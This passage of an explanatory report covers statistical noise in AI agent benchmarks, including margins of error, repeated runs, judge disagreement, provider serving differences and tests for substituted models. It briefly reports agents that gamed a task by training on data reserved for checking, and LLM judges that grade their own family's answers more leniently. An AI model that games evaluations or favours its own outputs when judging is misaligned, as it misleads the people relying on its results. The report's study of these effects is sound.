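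Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models:

standard error of the difference = √(4.9² + 4.9²) = 6.9 points

margin = 1.96 × 6.9 = 13.6 points

Two models that score around 60% must therefore differ by about 14 points before a tester can confidently rule out chance.

This calculation treats the models as if each had attempted its own random set of tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, a hard task usually lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task, and working out the standard error from those differences:

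standard error = √(variance of the task differences / n)

Suppose that models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks once each:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 53 | 12 |
| A fails | 2 | 33 |

Model A scores 65% and model B scores 55%. If their results were independent, the margin of error on this 10-point gap would be 13.5 points, so the gap could be luck. Comparing the models task by task reduces the margin to 7.1 points, so A is probably the better model on tasks like these.

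How much a task-by-task comparison reduces the margin of error depends on how often the two models pass and fail the same tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models, including pairs on SWE-bench Verified. Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one run per task, the standard error of a task-by-task difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. If two models each pass about 60% of 100 tasks, comparing them task by task cuts the margin of error on their difference from about 14 points to about 10.

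### Thirty Android tasks

In Android Bench 2.0, agents build, extend and convert Android apps. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives the September results, based on five runs of each of the 30 tasks. GPT-6 Astra came first with 28.0%, with a 95% range of 13.3% to 42.0%.

Astra passed six tasks every time, failed 19 every time and had mixed results on five. If only those 30 tasks mattered, luck in the runs would give a margin of error of about 3 points. The published range is much wider because a different set of 30 tasks could easily have included more or fewer that Astra can do.

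Android Developers lists the passes on each task, which is enough to calculate both kinds of margin for Astra's lead over the next four models. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran in Codex, but the other three models ran in their own vendors' harnesses, so Astra's lead over those three may partly reflect the harness.

| Compared with Astra | Astra's lead in points | Margin if independent | Margin task by task |
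|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.0 | 17.7 | 11.5 |

The test can't distinguish Astra from any of the next three models, but it can distinguish Astra from Qwen3.8 Max. Qwen's published range (4.7% to 24.0%) still overlaps Astra's, so an overlap doesn't show that two models have the same pass rate.

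The 30 tasks also come from only 11 apps, and nine of the tasks involve the same food-delivery app. Miller warns that related tasks provide less evidence than unrelated ones. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Grouping the Android tasks by app barely changes the margin between Astra and Fable, although 11 apps are too few for a precise estimate.

### Why repeated runs do not replace more tasks

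With K runs of each task, the standard error of a score has two parts:

standard error = √((task variance + run variance / K) / n)

The task variance reflects how much the chance of passing differs between tasks, and the run variance reflects luck on a given task. Adding runs shrinks only the run variance, while adding tasks shrinks both.

ShellBench's results are enough to estimate the two parts for Astra. If a task has a chance p of success, three runs give a mixture of passes and failures with probability 3p(1 − p). The share of tasks with mixed results is pass@3 minus pass^3, so:

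run variance = (0.751 − 0.488) / 3 = 0.088

total variance = 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234

task variance = 0.234 − 0.088 = 0.147

For Astra in one harness at one effort level, this gives:

| Size of test | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 4.8 |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 4.2 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 3.8 |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 3.4 |

Doubling the number of tasks therefore does more for the precision of Astra's score than any number of repeats.

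Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models. When both attempt the same tasks, much of the task variance cancels out, and Wang found that luck in the runs usually causes most of the rest. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the gap between a model scoring 50% and another model would need to be 11 points to exceed the noise if their scores are treated as independent. Comparing the two problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Each model may still do better on different problems, and only more problems can reduce that part of the noise.

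### The three leaders on ShellBench

Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol finished within 1.1 points of each other on ShellBench. Each attempted the 100 tasks 45 times across the five harnesses and three effort levels, so luck in the runs mostly averages out. The difference between any two of them still has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, assuming Sol's results vary as much as Astra's. The gap is therefore too small to establish which of the three is best, even on these exact tasks.

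If the comparison is meant to cover everyday errands in general, the margin of error must also allow for the choice of tasks. Koc and colleagues publish task-by-task intervals only for safety failures, where the interval for the difference between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon extends about 5 points either way. The interval for pass rates is probably at least as wide, because pass rates vary more from task to task. If so, the 3.8-point gap between Gemini's pass rate and Astra's higher one could also be noise. Muse Wonder Full's pass rate is 15 points below Astra's, which is more than the roughly 11-point margin that would apply if their results were independent.

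By Wang's rule of thumb, a test with one run per task would need about 7,400 tasks for a 1.1-point gap to exceed its margin. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are equal, which takes an equivalence test like the one in AgentFloor.

### What repeated runs reveal

Astra's results on ShellBench were fairly consistent, since about three quarters of its sets of three runs were all passes or all failures. Three passes don't prove that a model is reliable, though, because a model with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it three times in a row 73% of the time.

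Other configurations are less consistent. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code on 107 tasks in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan activities such as schedules and deliveries. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 in all three runs. Among the hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one in all three runs. On an expense claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

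A model's overall score can stay steady between runs while its results on individual cases change. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 ran five times on 32 coding cases. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, but its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest study of this kind in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times for each combination. The best run of a combination beat its worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran each version of an agent once could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

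Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the likeliest next word, didn't remove the variation. Two runs at this setting began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one searched a single file without checking that it was the right place, while the other searched the whole directory. The first put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second passed. The setting can also change what a test measures. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

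Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap:

runs per configuration = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point gap between models takes nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. These counts account only for random variation between runs, so even 36 runs would show that one model leads on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not that it is better at code repair in general.

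Random variation between runs mostly changes the order of agents that are close together in a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, compared three rounds for eight agents. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, but the third and fourth swapped places, and the fifth to seventh changed order.

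Results on a single task are much noisier than average results on a benchmark with hundreds. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored its predictions on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran each pairing of three harnesses and two open-weight models 52 times. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average scores did between the best and worst pairings. A comparison of two pairings based on three runs of each favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time, and a reliable comparison would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

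The best program from three runs was usually better than the program from a single run, provided that someone first removed the runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke them, mostly by training on data meant only for checking, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

### When judges disagree

The grader also adds noise. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the same 500 customer-support conversations. Five LLM judges and a set of fixed rules separately graded every conversation. The table shows six of the models.

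| Model | Passed by the rules | Strictest judge | Most lenient judge | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 25.0% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.8% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 21.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.0% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

The five judges largely agreed on the order of the models, and all of them put GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.4 mini second and Gemini 2.5 Flash third. But their scores varied widely, by 25 points for GPT-5.4. The most lenient judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a higher score than the strictest judge gave GPT-5.4, so comparing scores from different judges can put the models in the wrong order.

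Ministral 8B tied for third under the rules but ranked thirteenth by the judges' average. The rules checked whether the agent called the required tools, recovered if it called an unavailable one, and ended the conversation. To pass with a judge, a run had to meet these checks and also resolve the customer's problem, follow the company's procedure, and avoid claiming actions it had not taken. Most of Ministral's 76-point drop therefore comes from the judges' stricter definition of success rather than from mistakes in their grading.

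Fixed scoring rules can also be wrong. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that the original scorer in their trade-data benchmark gave an invented set of records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct set. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the right answer.

Any two of the customer-support judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts on average, which sounds better than it is. Most runs failed, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

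kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.524, which Laskar and colleagues call moderate. They had no human verdicts to compare with, so their results can't show which judge was right.

An agent's rank can depend on which judge grades it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of phone-operating agents were between 76% and 91% accurate, and that the choice of judge could change an agent's rank by up to 13 places.

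### Checking a judge against people

Koc and colleagues asked people to grade a sample of ShellBench criteria without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. The judge and the people agreed on 89.9% of 278 decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. People agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they agreed with 10 of its 17 fails, so ShellBench's rates of safety failure may be too high, although 17 decisions is a very small sample.

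That level of agreement is good by current standards. Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 judges on 2,458 individual criteria in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). The best scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding runs, where the evidence is spread over a much longer text. These scores give equal weight to criteria that were met and criteria that weren't. Two groups of people who labelled the same criteria agreed on 90.4% of them. Some judges do better on other material, such as GPT-5.5 in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, about as often as it agreed with itself on a second attempt.

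A ShellBench run must meet every criterion to pass, so agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on whole runs. If the judge were right 89.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of a typical task's seven or eight criteria right only about 45% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample appears to contain extra fails, where the judge was wrong more often. An error on one criterion also doesn't change the result of a run that fails on another.

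The judge also sometimes gives the same submission different grades. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Using the majority verdict from repeated grading can reduce this noise, but it may take many votes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges chose the better of two answers, and their verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 votes.

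### Whether judges favour their own vendor's models

Extra votes from a judge can't remove a bias that affects every vote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for such a bias in yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, where it should be hardest to find. They compared how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met in its own answers and in unrelated models' answers.

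Most models used as judges graded their own answers more leniently than those of other models. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure when the failure was its own, although it made few errors and was 97% accurate overall. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on HealthBench, where it wrongly credited its own answers less often than those of other models.

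The bias extends to agents and to related models. In a test of complaint handling, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that each of four judges most favoured agents from its own model family, with GPT-5 showing the weakest preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, probably because judges favour answers that resemble their own even when the names are hidden.

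In an extra test by Laskar and colleagues, every judge except GPT-5 itself scored Qwen3.5 27B above GPT-5, which may mean that GPT-5 scored itself too high. But GPT-5.5, from the same vendor, gave GPT-5 its lowest score, so judges don't always give higher scores to models from their own vendor.

This matters for ShellBench because Sol judged most of the tasks, including its own runs and Astra's. On the 86 tasks in the main judged group, Astra scored 1.4 points above Claude Fable 5.2. On the other 14, ten of which were graded by code tests, Fable scored about 4 points above Astra and 2 above Sol. A bias towards OpenAI's models would produce this pattern, but 14 tasks are far too few to rule out chance.

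A bias of one or two points could determine the order of the three leading models. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. When scores are this close, a tester would do better to have people grade a sample of whole runs from each leading model, or to use tasks that code can check.

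## Whether a named model is the same behind every provider

A gap larger than the noise in runs and grading may still come from the provider that serves the model. Smyth and colleagues found a likely example in their file reviews when they ran DeepSeek V4 Flash through two providers with the same harness, tasks and effort setting. The agent missed 61% of the planted defects through Baidu and 42% through Novita.

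Each provider served 50 runs, which gave the agent 150 chances to report a defect. If those chances were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, well below the 19-point gap. But an agent that skims the files tends to miss several defects at once. If every run found either all of its defects or none, the margin would be about 20 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but not certainly. For Qwen3.8 27B, the difference was 4 points (42% through Alibaba and 38% through Novita), which could easily be luck.

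### How serving changes a model

Providers can differ in every step needed to answer a request with the same model. They have to load the model's weights (a file of numbers), convert the conversation into the format the model learned in training, pick each next token, and convert the output back into messages and tool calls.

Many providers save memory by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds its value. But according to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the start of fine-tuning, so a 4-bit copy is the model its developer intended.

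If the tester doesn't set the sampling temperature, the provider's default applies. Some providers ignore the temperature even when the tester sets it. In code-repair runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the wrong temperature lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points.

**Length limits.** A provider may cap the length of the context or the answer below what the model can handle. A reasoning model that reaches the cap stops in the middle of its thinking and gives no answer.

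Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two 0.004s together first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.01. When two next words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, even at temperature 0.

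Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts at temperature 0. At the rate she measured, 30 repeats would produce about seven different answers from GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers and about three from a Llama model on a local machine. The difference may be due to the models rather than the hosting, and many of the answers may have differed only in wording.

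Batching mostly adds random variation, which repeated runs average out. Length limits and faulty message conversion hurt an agent's score more, because they lower it every time and can end a run.

### Why a malformed tool call can end a run

A harness can run a tool only if the serving software passes it a call in the right format. A stray bracket or a wrong label, which someone reading a chat could ignore, can therefore prevent the tool from running. If the software doesn't recognise the call, the harness receives an ordinary message, and it usually treats a message without a tool call as a sign that the agent has finished.

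In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. On a test of 4,000 requests, the first attempt with vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own service produced 1,286.

Most of the loss came from the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. That text should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. A security rule in vLLM dropped the instruction to add the marker, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The template also mishandled empty messages and printed a piece of code into the prompt. vLLM also discarded usable tool calls labelled "search:2" because it expected labels such as "functions.search:2".

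Repairs to the template raised valid calls to 1,007. The model then called tools at the right moments about as consistently as Moonshot's service did from one repeat to the next. But 318 calls still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the model's output so that it can call only the offered tools, which vLLM couldn't yet do.

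### Moonshot AI's tests of other providers

After many complaints about tool calls, Moonshot AI began testing the companies that serve its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider the same 4,000 requests and checks what share of the resulting tool calls are valid. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Served by | Valid calls, Kimi K2 Thinking | Valid calls, Kimi K2 0905 |
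|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Novita | 96.5% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.0% | 96.7% |

A provider that serves one model well may not serve another well. K2 0905 made no invalid calls on DeepInfra, but K2 Thinking made many. AtlasCloud did far better with K2 Thinking.

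These error rates would matter little in a chat but can make a long task fail. If one invalid call ended the run, an agent that needed 20 calls would complete them all 81% of the time with K2 Thinking on SiliconFlow, 42% on AtlasCloud and 4% on Together. These figures are a worst case, since many harnesses return the error to the model and let it try again.

A call can also be valid but unnecessary. The verifier therefore checks whether a provider's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service does:

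precision = share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made

recall = share of Moonshot's tool calls that the provider also made

similarity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Moonshot AI's own service averages only 76% on this similarity measure when it repeats the K2 Thinking test, because the model's choices vary. Moonshot accepts any score above 73%. The provider Chutes scored 68%. It called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's service did so on 1,958. For K2 0905, the threshold is 80%. Every tool call from the provider Groq was valid, but its similarity was only 70%.

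Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it gains when competitors look unreliable. But it published the test program and half of the requests, which lets others check the results. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also cites an Andon Labs evaluation that favoured the official service for tool calls. The table is a year old, so providers may have since fixed many of these faults.

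Problems also occurred outside tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, traces a significant share of odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces the recommended temperature when the model is reasoning. The company also found widespread differences between its service and other providers', and expanded the verifier to six checks. One uses long mathematical answers to expose memory faults and lost precision that short answers would miss, and another has the model repair code as an agent. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so few testers will run it before every comparison.

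### What Epoch AI found across providers

Independent testers have found the same faults. For *why benchmarking is hard*, published in December 2025, Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and changed only the provider. Every model's score varied by provider.

Some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, and others cut answers off below their advertised limits. The open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to attempt the test properly, and several providers don't allow that many. The researchers sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers. Their reasoning-effort setting didn't reach Amazon Bedrock, so the model did equally well there at all three effort levels. A tester who saw only those scores could conclude that effort makes no difference.

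Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for comparisons made soon after release, when readers are most interested and the serving software has the most bugs.

Epoch AI calls the provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. That is plausible for question-and-answer tests, which have no harness. But for agents that repair code, Epoch AI says in the same article that the harness matters most, with differences of up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers counted a request as failed if it still returned an error after three retries, so some of the gaps between providers reflect overloaded servers rather than worse answers. For its published benchmark scores, Epoch AI normally reruns such requests until they succeed.

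Even one provider can offer the same model through interfaces that give different results. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most testers use, according to Epoch AI. One possible cause is that an interface drops the model's earlier reasoning. For example, SemiAnalysis says the harness must pass Kimi K3's earlier reasoning back to it with each tool result. Dropping that reasoning handicaps the model in the same way that the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol.

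### Testing which model an endpoint serves

A tester can rarely inspect a provider's servers, but can compare what comes out of them with what the published weights produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. Give the published weights about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each.
2. Collect as many answers from the provider's endpoint, the address that accepts requests for the model.
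3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character.
4. Check whether answers from the two sources match each other less than answers from the same source do.

The distance between the two sources is:

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint − 2 × similarity between them

If answers from the same source match at 30% of positions on average and answers from different sources match at 25%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. To check whether chance could explain a distance that large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

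In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models failed this test. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each check cost less than a dollar. A failed test shows that the output has changed, but not that it has become worse. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between an endpoint's distance from the published weights and the difference in accuracy.

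Even an honest provider can fail a test of whether it serves the named model if it uses a different temperature or adds its own instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They score how unlikely each answer would be if the named model had written it. They then fit one temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for most differences in settings, and count the answers that still look very unlikely. A few such answers are normal, but many suggest that another model wrote some of them.

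The test raised false alarms in at most 7% of simulated checks on each of 26 ordinary endpoints for a Qwen and a Gemma model. When a cheaper or older model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when Qwen3.6 27B stood in for its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, and in one version of that case it never detected the swap. Mei and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for the same range of settings, but it detected none of the 10% swaps they tried it on.

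Lower precision was hard to detect. Three endpoints that served Qwen with 4-bit weights passed almost every check. On long answers, 4-bit Gemma endpoints failed 2% to 53% of checks, but most of these endpoints also ignored the temperature setting, so precision may not be the cause. One Qwen provider that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of checks on short answers and 99% on long ones. Hidden instructions could greatly affect an agent because they may conflict with those from the harness.

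### Resellers and mixtures of closed models

Both tests need a trusted copy of the model, which for a closed model means the vendor's own service. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with that service by asking questions near the limit of the model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints.

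Testers who buy access to closed models from unofficial resellers risk getting a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three such services. On one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers that differed measurably from OpenAI's own on both mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the sampled answers. A reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out.

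A reseller may replace the model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes the output as a mixture:

output = (1 − e) × named model + e × cheaper model

Here e is the share of requests that go to the cheaper model. A small share can affect many agent runs, because each run makes many requests. If 10% of requests go to the cheaper model at random, a run with 20 requests has an 88% chance of having at least one go to that model.

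A vendor can also have a legitimate reason to serve a mixture of models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Suppose Fable would pass 70% of runs on a set of security tasks, the weaker model would pass 45%, and the safeguards send one run in five to the weaker model. The measured pass rate would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45% = 65%. On tasks that were equally hard for Fable but never triggered the safeguards, it would be 70%.

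The record of a run shows a refusal, as when Fable 5 refused one of the Rails repairs, but the only sign of a switch to another model may be slightly weaker work. Comparing a reseller with Anthropic's own service wouldn't reveal the switch, because it happens inside that service. Testers need the vendor to state with each response which model produced it, and need to save that information. The name in the request, such as "claude-fable-5.2" in ShellBench, records only which model they asked for.

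### Which way the bias runs

Most serving faults lower scores, because a cut-off answer, a discarded tool call or an overloaded server can turn a pass into a failure but rarely a failure into a pass. These faults affect open-weight models more, since any company can serve them, while testers usually reach a closed model through its own vendor. A poor provider can therefore make an open model look further behind closed models than it would if it were served correctly.

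Differences between providers probably don't explain much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 27-point gap with GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench. Koc and colleagues accessed Kimi through Moonshot AI and Fireworks. In Moonshot's tests a year earlier, every tool call through either provider was valid, although those tests used older Kimi models.

A careless provider's score understates what a model's weights can do, but a score from the developer's own service can overstate what they do without help. Moonshot's service, for example, corrects the labels of earlier tool calls and stops the model from calling tools that aren't available. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on plain serving software gets neither kind of help.

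### Scoring the weights or the service

One response is to score what users receive. A company that buys DeepSeek V4 Flash from Baidu doesn't benefit if the same weights find more defects on another provider, and a request that fails because a server is overloaded still fails for the customer. Smyth and colleagues come close to this position by describing their combined DeepSeek and Qwen results as measuring a fixed mixture of providers.

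Buyers have good reason to test a service before paying for it, but testers should report the provider with the score. A combined score for DeepSeek doesn't describe Baidu's service or Novita's, and customers of a third provider can't rely on it. To find out what the weights can do, testers should use the developer's service or a carefully checked copy. Epoch AI warns that developers' services often offer weaker data security guarantees than other providers, so testers with private tasks may have to run a copy.

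In either case, the tester has to know which provider served each run. By default, OpenRouter can send two requests from the same run to different providers. Smyth and colleagues prevented this by pinning: they set the provider in every request and turned off automatic replacements. They then checked OpenRouter's records and found that no run had mixed providers.

Koc and colleagues pinned both DeepSeek models to DeepSeek's own service. They dropped V4.1 Flash from Hermes because Hermes would have had to be modified to pin it, and the modified version would no longer have been comparable with the other harnesses. They were less strict with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score combines results from two providers. Outside testers can't repeat the Muse Wonder Full runs, because Meta served that model through an endpoint that isn't open to the public.

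## Whether an earlier score still describes a hosted model

Pinning a provider keeps the service the same during one test, but the provider can later change what it serves under a model's name. The best-known evidence of this is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), for which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. The March version was right about whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

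Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the change in GPT-4's behaviour didn't mean it had lost an ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so a test made up of composite numbers would have reversed the result. Many of the June programs failed only because GPT-4 had started adding formatting marks around its code, and the test ran these as part of the code.

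Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test. On the expanded test, accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the March version was not just guessing. They attributed part of the fall to the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step, so a different prompt might have recovered some of the loss.

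A change in an agent's behaviour can do as much harm as a lost ability, because a harness written for one format will fail a run that uses another. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the harm can be as great for people who had built products on the old behaviour. But a developer can often fix a change in behaviour with a new prompt.

The weights behind a model's name, the software that serves them, the harness, and the benchmark can all change between two test dates, as can the websites and programs the benchmark relies on.

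### New weights behind an old name

In 2023, "gpt-4" was an alias, a name that the vendor can point at a new model. Customers who used it moved from the March version to the June version without changing anything. Those who asked for a snapshot, a dated version that the vendor says it will not change, kept the same version.

Other vendors use aliases too. In 2025, Anthropic pointed model names ending in "-latest" to each new snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and advised customers to use dated names in their products.

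A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic treats claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. A tester therefore has to look up each name in the vendor's documentation.

### The same weights on faulty servers

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a reply recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that the model file had never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere that drift could happen. In August 2025, however, faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse even though the weights stayed the same.

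Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs. The dates and causes in this table come from Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 16% in the worst hour |
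| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not stated |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not stated |
| A compiler bug disturbed the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks | Not stated |

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. If each request was misrouted independently of the others, a run of 20 requests would have had a 15% chance of including at least one misrouted request at the start, and a 97% chance in the worst hour. These figures are upper limits on the share of runs harmed, since a misrouted request could still get a good answer.

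Customers of other providers might never have encountered the routing error. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but on Google Cloud the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

Anthropic didn't open an incident until early September, about a month after the first bug appeared. Its notice of 9 September listed two faults and left complaints about Opus 4.1 unresolved. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models, and it published the full explanation on 17 September. A tester who ran Sonnet 4 in August and checked the status page the same day would have seen no warning.

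Outages are easier to spot because they leave error messages in the logs. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes about two hours of increased errors in January, when mismatched settings overloaded some servers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed over 37 minutes on 16 June, and that requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at that rate for another 80 minutes.

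If one in ten requests fails and the harness never retries, only 12% of runs with 20 requests will finish. If the harness retries each request up to three times and the failures are independent, 99.8% will. The same outage can therefore sharply lower a model's score in one harness and barely change it in another.

### Safeguards that change after launch

Serving software also includes filters that decide which requests a model may answer. Anthropic says that the weights behind a model's name are fixed, but that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

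The differences may not have been minor for Claude Fable 5. At its launch in June 2026, the model had a safeguard against its use in developing frontier language models, and users couldn't see when it was active. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong trade-off and that it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that its classifiers might wrongly flag more requests while they were being refined.

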